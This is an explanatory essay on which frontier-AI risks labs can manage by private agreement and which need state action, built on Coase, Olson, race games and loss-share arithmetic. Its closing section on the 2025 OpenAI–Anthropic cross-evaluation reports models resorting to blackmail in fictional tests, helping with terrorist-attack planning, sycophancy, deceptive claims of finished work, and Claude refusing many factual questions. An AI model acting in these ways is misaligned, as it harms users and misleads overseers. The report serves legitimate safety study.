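# Which AI risks labs can manage by private agreement, and which need state action

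## Externalities, public goods and the conditions for a private bargain

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They can reduce some of the risks from those models by private agreement, meaning commitments to each other that no law requires. Other risks may need state action, meaning publicly enforced rules, taxes, liability or prohibitions. Economists have long studied this kind of choice in cases such as factory smoke, straying cattle and price cartels, and their work helps show which AI risks belong in each group.

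Suppose two labs agree to test each other's models before release. Each gives up some staff time and secrecy but learns about faults its own testers missed, and either can refuse if the terms look poor. Now suppose the same labs agree on how much risk of a pandemic the public should bear from their models. The worry is that someone uses AI to design a pathogen. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a single motivated person with AI assistance could potentially do what once took a team of experts. Both labs might be content with the level of risk they agree on, but the people who would fall ill took no part in the talks and could not refuse the terms.

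The harm to those people is an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who had no say in it. In principle the labs could include them in the bargain, but the obstacle is transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the affected parties, negotiating with them, and monitoring and enforcing a deal. These costs are modest for two companies with lawyers but enormous for the population of a country.

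The kind of benefit also matters. Nobody can keep others from enjoying a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. A lower pandemic risk is a public good because it protects people who paid nothing towards it as fully as those who paid. Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A club good is a shared benefit from which members can exclude outsiders, such as a database of model failures that only subscribing labs can read.

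Whether something is a public good depends partly on the group in question. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gives the example of a parade, which is free to everyone in the tall buildings along the route but requires a ticket in the stands. Safety research is somewhat similar, because a lab can publish a method or share it only with partners. Publishing is not always the better choice. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) notes that some safety measures also advance capabilities, so sharing them widely conflicts with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

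### Coase and the two-party bargain

The usual starting point for private solutions is *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which the economist Ronald Coase argued that the harm a business does to others is reciprocal. If smoke from A's factory bothers B, stopping the smoke hurts A, so he argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Most economists of his time instead followed Arthur Pigou and thought the state should restrain a harmful business by making it pay damages, taxing it or making it move.

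His main illustration is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. A third steer destroys another 3 dollars' worth of crops each year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, keeping that steer costs him 3 dollars in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. The steer costs him 3 dollars under either rule, so the law affects which of the two men is richer but not the size of the herd.

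Later economists turned this argument into the "Coase theorem", which George Stigler named in 1966. Dozens of inconsistent versions exist. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) defends one of them as logically valid. In that version, if agents are rational and there are no transaction costs, resources will be allocated efficiently no matter how the law initially assigns the rights to them.

The same reasoning applies to two labs. Suppose, with invented figures, that lab A's carelessness costs lab B 15 million dollars, and that A could prevent the whole loss with a precaution costing 6 million. If A isn't legally liable for the loss, B will pay up to 15 million for the precaution and A will accept anything above 6 million. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of 9 million. If A is liable, it will take the precaution without negotiating, because 6 million is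 less than the 15 million it would owe in damages. If the precaution cost 20 million, A wouldn't take it under either rule, and on these figures it shouldn't, because the precaution would cost more than the loss it prevents.

Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". He said that a real deal requires finding out whom to deal with, telling them one wants to deal, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. These steps often cost enough to prevent the deal. Medema describes the negotiation result as a useful fiction that shows Pigou's remedies are unnecessary in the frictionless world that economic theory then assumed. About two-thirds of Coase's article deals with a world where bargaining has costs. He also avoided the word "externality" because he believed it implied a need for state action.

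When bargaining is costly, Coase's conclusions are more even-handed than his reputation suggests. He thought government regulation was especially likely to help when a harm such as smoke involves many people and private bargaining would be expensive. But he warned that regulation has its own costs, that the administration behind it is fallible, subject to political pressure and free of competition, and that general rules will catch some cases they don't fit. He thought it was sometimes best to leave the harm alone. Economists still disagree about how useful the Coase theorem is. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) reviewed environmental textbooks and found that six present it as a curiosity with little practical value, while eight treat it more favourably.

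### The same loss spread over fifteen million people

Now suppose lab A's carelessness costs 15 million people 1 dollar each, and joining the talks costs each person 2 dollars in time and trouble. The total loss is still 15 million dollars and the precaution still costs 6 million, but no one will spend 2 dollars to save 1, so no one joins. Even if everyone joined out of public spirit, the talks would cost 30 million dollars to secure a gain of 9 million.

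Lower transaction costs would not be enough to secure the bargain, because people could still free ride. Suppose an app brings the cost of joining down to 10 cents. An equal share of A's minimum price is 40 cents, so each person could spend 50 cents to save a dollar, and the group would gain. But a person who doesn't join saves the whole dollar if the others pay, and her 40 cents will not decide whether A receives its 6 million. Everyone else has the same incentive, so the deal fails even though transaction costs no longer prevent it.

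Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, modeled this problem formally. They argued that in a truly voluntary agreement, people first decide independently whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. Outcomes in their public-goods model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient outcome.

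Experimental results are somewhat more favorable to voluntary talks. Hong and Lim (2016) ran the two-stage game with human subjects and found that outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly with more players. However, laboratory subjects already know that there is a game and that others are playing it, which fifteen million strangers would first have to find out.

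When the parties cannot bargain, the legal starting point determines the outcome. If A is free to be careless, the public loses 15 million dollars that a 6 million dollar precaution would have saved. If a rule requires the precaution, society is 9 million better off, less the cost of administering the rule. The same rule would do harm if the precaution cost 20 million, because A could not realistically buy consent from 15 million people to go without it and would have to spend 20 million to prevent a 15 million loss. A regulator therefore needs reasonable estimates of both the cost of the precaution and the loss it prevents, whereas two bargaining labs each need to know only their own figure.

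### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson, who later wrote with Dixit, had already asked why some groups act on a shared interest and others do not. He argued that people in a large group will not act on a shared interest, even when they all agree on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing. Many scholars had assumed that people with a common interest would naturally pursue it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

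Olson gave three cumulative reasons why larger groups find it harder to act in their common interest. As a group grows, each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit they produce for everyone. It also becomes less likely that any single member, or any small subset, gains enough to bear the cost alone. And the cost of organising, which the group must meet before it obtains anything, rises. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example that in a group of ten identical members each receives a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, while in a group of a million each receives a millionth. With two large firms, by contrast, each firm's conduct visibly affects the other's profits, so both have a reason to keep bargaining until they have exhausted the joint gain.

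There are few leading AI developers, so they fall into what Olson treats as a middle range. No member of such a group would necessarily provide the shared benefit alone, but every member notices when another stops contributing. Olson calls the result indeterminate, meaning the group may or may not cooperate. When small groups do cooperate, they usually provide less of the benefit than would be best for the group, and the member with the most at stake tends to carry a disproportionate share of the burden. If an agreement needs everyone, as a pact to slow a race between labs might, a single holdout can demand most of the gain in return for joining.

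The difficulty of cooperation also depends on whose effort determines the outcome. AI Impacts (2016) classifies global public goods on this basis. A single country can provide asteroid defence for everyone, and at least one probably has the means and motive to do so. Nuclear non-proliferation requires many countries to forgo something each of them wants. A good safety test is like asteroid defence in that one lab can invent and publish it for everyone. A promise by all labs to withhold a dangerous type of model looks more like non-proliferation, and one defector could undo much of its value.

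Club goods are easier to provide by private agreement because non-payers can be excluded, though this helps less than it seems to. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) give examples where bargaining over a club good ends inefficiently even with clear property rights and no transaction costs. Some parties do better by staying out while the others build the good, then negotiating for access. A lab could do the same with a shared testing facility.

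Olson's claim about large groups fails in a model by Esteban and Ray, where members partly use up the public good and each further contribution costs the contributor more than the last. Conlon and Pecorino (2022) examine what happens when taking part also carries a fixed cost, like the 2 dollars in the example above. They reject an earlier finding that large groups would still provide the good if rivalry over it were low enough. Their argument assumes that the benefit per person from a given total contribution shrinks towards nothing as the group grows, which fits a shared pot of money better than protection from disease. Battaglini and Palfrey's *Organizing for Collective Action* (2024) studies groups that succeed only if some fraction of members take part at a cost. As the group grows very large, the probability of success approaches one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction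 falls. Group size alone therefore does not determine whether a deal succeeds, but a deal that needs contributions from much of the public is still unlikely to succeed.

Small groups organise easily, but their agreements may harm outsiders. Olson pointed out that a public good for one group may be harmful to everybody else, as a tariff is good for the industry that lobbied for it and bad for its customers. Two labs can agree to exchange safety tests because so few parties are involved, and this would equally help them settle on a lax standard for risks that other people bear. The fact that labs reached an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is good for outsiders.

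### From collective action to AI

de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, brought this body of theory to AI, where they found a sizable literature with little grounding in the social science of collective action. They separate situations in which individual and collective interests converge, such as agreeing on a common technical platform, from those in which they diverge, such as a race where each developer gains by hurrying and all lose if safety suffers. In a summary of the work, de Neufville (2021) adds that interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and its supply does not run down with use. That is a description of a club good, and it helps explain why shared testing is a more promising subject for private agreement than public exposure to pandemics.

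The primer compares three types of solution: government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation, in which the people concerned make and keep their own rules. De Neufville and Baum conclude that all three can help but no single type is likely to cover all AI problems, so they favour a mix of solutions at different scales. Coase and Olson had already given reasons to expect gaps. Markets struggle when the losers are numerous and nobody can exclude non-payers, self-organisation weakens as groups grow, and regulation is costly and regulators can misjudge the case. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's account of the primer adds that governance has to take into account how transparent AI developers are about their technology. De Neufville acknowledged that much work remained to design arrangements for specific problems, so the primer does not settle which solution suits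 which risk.

### Four questions for any AI risk

The recurring conditions in this literature suggest four questions. The list is a synthesis and does not appear in this form in Coase, Olson, or de Neufville and Baum.

1. Are those who bear the loss party to the deal? A bargain takes account of a loss only if the loser, or someone who answers to the loser, has a say in the terms. Two labs that test each other's models largely meet this condition for harms to themselves. On pandemic risk they do not come close.

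2. Can the parties see a breach? Olson's small groups hold together because members notice each other's conduct, and he adds that how much they notice depends on the information the group arranges to collect. A lab can tell when its partner has refused access to a model. It may have no way of knowing that the partner skipped a precaution inside its own building.

3. Can they punish a breach? Olson uses the term "selective incentives" for rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Professional associations, for instance, give members access to insurance and referrals. Labs can shut a defector out of the next round of tests, which is a real penalty only if the defector wanted to take part. A state can fine or prohibit, and it can do so to a company that never agreed to anything.

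4. Can money make good the loss? Coase's cattle-raiser can pay for a ton of grain and leave the farmer as well off as before. A payment between labs can do the same for lost revenue or a delayed product. It cannot do so for people who have died, and Grey and Segerie point out that after an existential catastrophe nobody could learn from the mistake and build better safeguards, which is why harms of that kind feature so heavily in the case for mandatory rules.

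## How much safety labs gain by agreeing with each other

Labs may break a private agreement, or keep it and still leave outsiders exposed to most of the harm because they chose terms that suit themselves. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when labs have reason to keep their word. Working out who bears a loss then shows how much safety the agreement can deliver.

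### Racing and caution in repeated play

Suppose two labs each decide, every few months, whether to be cautious or to race. A cautious lab finishes its safety tests before releasing a model, and a racing lab cuts them short to release sooner. The table shows invented payoffs for one round.

| | Lab B is cautious | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
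| Lab A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from racing against a cautious rival (here 5), R for mutual caution (3), P for mutual racing (1) and S for being cautious alone (0). If two labs play only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and journalists have described the labs' position this way, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

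Labs that meet again can punish a breach. Suppose each promises to stay cautious while the other does, and to race for good after any breach. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a lab puts on a payoff one round from now, as a fraction of the same payoff today. A lab that keeps the promise gets R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

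R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For a lab with δ = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14, so the agreement can hold without a court to enforce it.

AI labs may not get many rounds, however. Suppose each round carries a chance q that one lab wins decisively, for instance by building a system that rivals can never match, and the game ends. A lab should then weight future rounds by the chance that they happen, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − q). With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5 it is 0.45, which is below the threshold. Keeping the promise is now worth about 5.5 and breaking it about 5.8, so cooperation fails. This assumes that racing doesn't change a lab's own chance of winning decisively. If racing improves that chance, the temptation to break the promise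 is greater.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if AI progress is fast enough, responsible development may be more like a game that companies play only once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate. Whether the promise holds depends heavily on how large q is. The idealised race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) runs for at least five rounds and then has a 0.2 chance of ending after each round, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. With q = 0.2 and the payoffs above, the effective discount factor would be 0.72 and the promise would hold.

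### When each lab prefers to match the other

Suppose a lab that races against a cautious rival gets only 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a lab that skipped tests its rival passed. Each lab now prefers caution if the other is cautious, since 3 is more than 2, and prefers racing only if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Both labs want the outcome where both are cautious, and each needs only enough confidence that the other will be. With these numbers, a lab should be cautious if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be cautious.

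An agreement is much easier to keep in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because no one gains by breaking it while the others comply. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, which are assurance games. If that is right, the same labs could find it easy to agree on how to test a model and hard to agree on how fast to build the next one.

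Askell and colleagues note that repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, two labs that both keep the promise get 30 each, while a lab that always races gets 14 against a promise-keeper and 10 against another racer. A promise-keeper gets 9 against a lab that always races, only 1 less than it would get by racing too. The promise is therefore worth making if the chance that the other lab will keep it is more than one in seventeen.

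In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without government. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

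The model summarises the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which has two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. Between the cutoffs both are equilibria, much as in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one illustration α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

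In this model a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. A risk could therefore be terrible for the public and still fall below the lower cutoff, if most of the damage fell on people outside the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that gave some weight to social losses would find it easier to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also studied what happens when rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, as when a lab uses a model internally before releasing it. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Similarly, in the two-lab game, if a breach stays hidden for two rounds instead of one, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten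 the delay.

### What favours cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, worked out more generally what makes a company willing to cooperate. If p is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution is the better choice when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. From this they derive five factors that favour cooperation:

- High trust: each company thinks it more likely that the other will cooperate, so p is higher.
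- Shared upside: mutual caution is worth more, so R is higher.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it is cautious and its rival is not, so S is higher.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting a cautious rival, so T is lower.
- Shared downside: mutual racing is worse for both, so P is lower.

Trust alone cannot solve a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that is certain its rival will be cautious still gets 5 by racing and only 3 by being cautious too. If racing carries a penalty of 3, the payoff for racing against a cautious rival (T) falls to 2 and the payoff when both race (P) falls to −2, so caution becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can all have this effect, and so can a penalty that labs set for themselves, if they can enforce it.

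Close competition works in the opposite direction because a small gain in speed could change who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0 if they don't mind who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

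When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity between teams, e, lowers these chances to zero and 60 percent. Merging teams and giving them a stake in each other's success would therefore both help, although in some cases in the model, extra teams reduce the danger.

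Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that information can make the race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone knows everything. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness because these teams choose only once and cannot respond to what a rival does. A team that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut safety and no way to deter the rival from doing the same. When firms can react over time, openness lets them catch a breach early. Labs that share information about their progress are therefore likely to be safer if they also have an agreement to enforce.

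### Why labs take too little care on their own

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even without an agreement. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. Askell and colleagues think these incentives also apply to AI companies, but more weakly.

Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't reward the safer company. The developers may not know either, because they have limited means of predicting how their systems will fail. Regulators also have trouble judging safety, and companies can often move to another country if they dislike the rules. There was very little regulation aimed at AI when Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, though there is more now. A very rapid advance could give a company a large lead before customers or courts had time to react to its mistakes.

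Much of the harm would also fall on people other than the company and its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of biased software for assessing criminal defendants, which harms the defendants rather than the courts that buy it. Some losses could be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and others could fall on future generations, who cannot sue or take their business elsewhere.

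They compare this with the pharmaceutical industry, where being early to market is also valuable but companies do not generally abandon safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability, industry standards and customers, which together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Companies still compete, but with a higher minimum standard of safety.

### The limit of a pact that everyone keeps

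How far labs could raise that floor by themselves depends on how much of the harm they bear. A lab's loss share is the fraction of a harm's total cost that it bears, for instance through lost sales, a damaged reputation or lawsuits. Suppose a precaution costs c and cuts the expected loss from some kind of accident by L.

A lab that acts alone and cares only about profit will adopt the precaution if c is less than its loss share times L. Labs in a pact will adopt it if c is less than their combined loss share times L, because they can divide the cost. The precaution is worthwhile for society if c is less than L.

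As an invented example, let L be 100 and suppose four labs each bear 3 percent of the loss. A single lab will pay up to 3 for the precaution, the four labs in a pact will together pay up to 12, and society should be willing to pay up to 100. If the precaution costs 8, no lab will adopt it alone, but the four will adopt it together. If it costs 40, they will reject it even though it would prevent a loss of 100.

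A perfectly kept pact therefore closes only the gap from 3 to 12. Better monitoring and stronger penalties between the labs would not close the remaining gap to 100, because the pact already does everything that serves its members' joint interest.

Even the smaller gap can be hard to close. If the precaution costs 8 and all four labs split the cost, each pays 2 to avoid a loss of 3. But if one lab stays out, the other three would together pay up to 9, so they would still gain by going ahead without it. The lab that stayed out then avoids a loss of 3 without paying, which is the problem Dixit and Olson found with voluntary participation. If the precaution costs 10, the deal needs all four labs, so none can free ride successfully, but any can hold out for better terms.

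Competition makes a pact more useful than these figures suggest. Suppose the precaution also delays a lab's next release, and rivals take business worth 2 from it. A lab acting alone will now adopt the precaution only if it costs less than 1. If all four labs adopt it together, no one falls behind and the pact's limit is still 12. So a pact can remove all the pressure of the race while the labs still ignore most of the harm to outsiders.

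The assumption that labs care only about profit is also too pessimistic. Askell and colleagues use it as a kind of worst case but don't believe it themselves, because the people who run and work for AI companies care about how their products affect others. Suppose each lab treats a loss to outsiders as if a tenth of it were its own. Outsiders bear 88 of the 100, so a lab acting alone would pay up to 11.8. The pact would pay up to 47.2, because each member would contribute something for the outsiders' sake. Concern for others and agreement between labs strengthen each other here, but the most the pact would pay is still less than half of the 100 it should be willing to pay.

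The labs' share of the losses could be much higher for other harms. If thieves stole technical secrets from the four labs and each lab bore 22 percent of the damage, the pact's limit would be 88 out of 100. Private agreement would then be nearly enough, and a regulator might not be worth its cost. The labs' combined share of the losses from a pandemic would be tiny unless something like liability law made them pay for other people's losses.

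### How much risk a pact could remove

These limits concern the cost of a precaution, so they don't show how much of the total risk a pact would remove. If cheap precautions prevent most of the danger, labs that bear a small share of the losses might still agree to most of what is needed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a case where labs gain a great deal by coordinating. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs devote half of their computing power to research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If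 a rule set one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

The difference comes from how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the period, before a lab accepts it. Gan calls this the hurdle. For labs acting together, it is the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25 percent. For a racing lab it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent. Only 0.5 percentage points of this come from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, while 7.5 come from the chance to take the prize from them.

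A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. More safety work without a limit on speed also reduces the risk less than one might hope. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent.

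The numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The model also favours coordination because it leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way, so a long delay costs them little. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up, although labs in this model cannot punish each other over time, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's. The common rule maximises the labs' own payoff, which Gan points out excludes both losses to outsiders and benefits to consumers, so the remaining 6 percent is the level of risk that is best for the labs and may not be best for anyone else.

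In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about pledges. In their model, two developers compete for a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more, but unsafe development risks a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, it gives developers the highest total payoff when the disaster risk is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, developers come to prefer safety on their own. Between those figures, they tend to choose unsafe development even though they would be better off if all of them were safe.

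Punishing all unsafe work would help in the middle range of risk, but it would also suppress fast work when the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let developers pledge to be safe before they start. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree, and a developer who refuses can take risks without punishment. If a developer breaks the pledge, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner who does this also loses some speed. Some developers in the model pledge dishonestly, some keep the pledge but leave the punishing to others, and developers tend to copy whoever is most successful. Han and colleagues find that pledges backed by sanctions lead to socially beneficial outcomes at all levels of risk in a short race, and that in the middle range they improve safety more than punishment alone.

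Social benefit here means the total payoff to developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), which extends the same model to study private regulators, likewise defines what society prefers as the sum of the AI companies' payoffs. This definition matters because it leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a disaster also does outsiders harm worth nine times the prize. Fast, unsafe work would then be worth its risk to society only if the chance of disaster were below about 3 percent, instead of 33. The developers' own payoffs would not change, so between 3 and 33 percent they would still refuse the pledge and take the risk. Sanctions would not affect them, because only developers who have pledged to be safe can be sanctioned.

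Cooperation can even make outsiders worse off. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), cooperation that speeds up development increases the total expected damage unless a fee makes the labs take account of that damage. A pact to share technical work could therefore be good for its members and bad for everyone else, as Olson warned about small groups in general. However, the paper's model also includes transaction costs that make direct cooperation unprofitable for the labs.

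### Whether labs are really in a race

Labs may not be racing in the sense that all these models assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and face less uncertainty about regulation. Some business research suggests that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line. A company or country that fears a disaster has a selfish reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

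The models also simplify the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among its limitations that it assumes two identical players and that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, however much they invest in it. Real labs differ, and a lab with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. Describing the situation as a race could also do some damage, because a lab that expects its rivals to cut corners has less reason to be careful.

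Askell and colleagues reply that a race doesn't need a finish line, because companies can compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Their argument applies if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are close together and no leader is entrenched. They present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. Some evidence suggests that people in the industry feel this pressure. Axios reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and that the signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. The signatories were arguing for a policy, so they aren't neutral, but they know the companies well.

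A contest without a finish line is also easier to restrain, because its low q gives labs many future rounds in which to reward caution and punish a breach. The objection is therefore a reason to be more hopeful that labs can keep an agreement. It affects what they would agree to much less, because the loss-share calculation does not depend on a race. Four labs that didn't want to overtake each other would still turn down a precaution that costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100 if only 12 of that loss would fall on them.

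## Shared evaluations and incident reports

Labs are most likely to agree on precautions that are cheap and mainly protect themselves. Testing each other's models and warning each other about failures both fit that description, and two labs are enough to begin. A warning from a rival can save a lab from repeating an expensive mistake. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that labs that share methods avoid duplicating each other's work.

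Common test formats also help the labs themselves, because adapting tests to every rival's system takes time and can distort the results. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which it hoped would inform standards for testing by outsiders.

Incident reports are harder to exchange than tests because a lab can hide an incident from its partners but can't hide a refusal to be tested. Suppose six labs each have one near miss a year. A lab that reports its near miss loses 2 units through embarrassment and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 1 unit from the report. If all six report, each lab gains 5 from the others' reports and loses 2 from its own, for a net gain of 3. But a lab that keeps quiet while the others report still gains the full 5, and the others may never learn that it had anything to report. A confidential channel makes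 reporting less damaging and so reduces the temptation to keep quiet, but a lab still does better by not reporting.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to the public. The labs used each other's ordinary developer interfaces but relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra protections.

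The two labs did not have quite equal access to each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. But OpenAI quoted passages of Claude's reasoning in its report. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the interface o3-pro required.

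Anthropic mainly wanted to know what harm a model might attempt if it had the opportunity. An automated auditor built on Claude Opus 4 placed the models in staged situations, and another copy of Claude graded the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

Bowman and colleagues found that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and often did so when simply asked. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail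 in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had modified the scenarios for those two models, so these figures are not comparable with its results for the others.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models kept to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and found that they did so as well as its own best models or slightly better. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of its factual questions. This kept false answers rare but made the models less useful, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on 13 tasks that can lead a model to deceive, for instance by claiming to have finished an impossible job. It ran each task 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

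The exercise also revealed faults in the tests. Anthropic's set-up suited Claude better than OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6 percent of transcripts. OpenAI's automatic grader gave Claude slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's staff checked by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. Both labs warned against exact comparisons, and OpenAI thought more standardised testing software would make future exercises easier.

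The labs exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but neither described any duty to fix a fault, delay a model or repeat the exercise. OpenAI still reported improvements on misuse and sycophancy in GPT-5, which it launched that August, and Anthropic reported the same for Claude Opus 4.1. It is unclear how much the exercise contributed, because OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched work it was already doing.

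Testing only public models also meant that customers could encounter any fault before the tests found it. Bowman and colleagues found some reassurance in the models having been in use for a while, which made major surprises less likely. The same could not be said of unreleased models, which included GPT-5 at the time of the tests. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have kept to public models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

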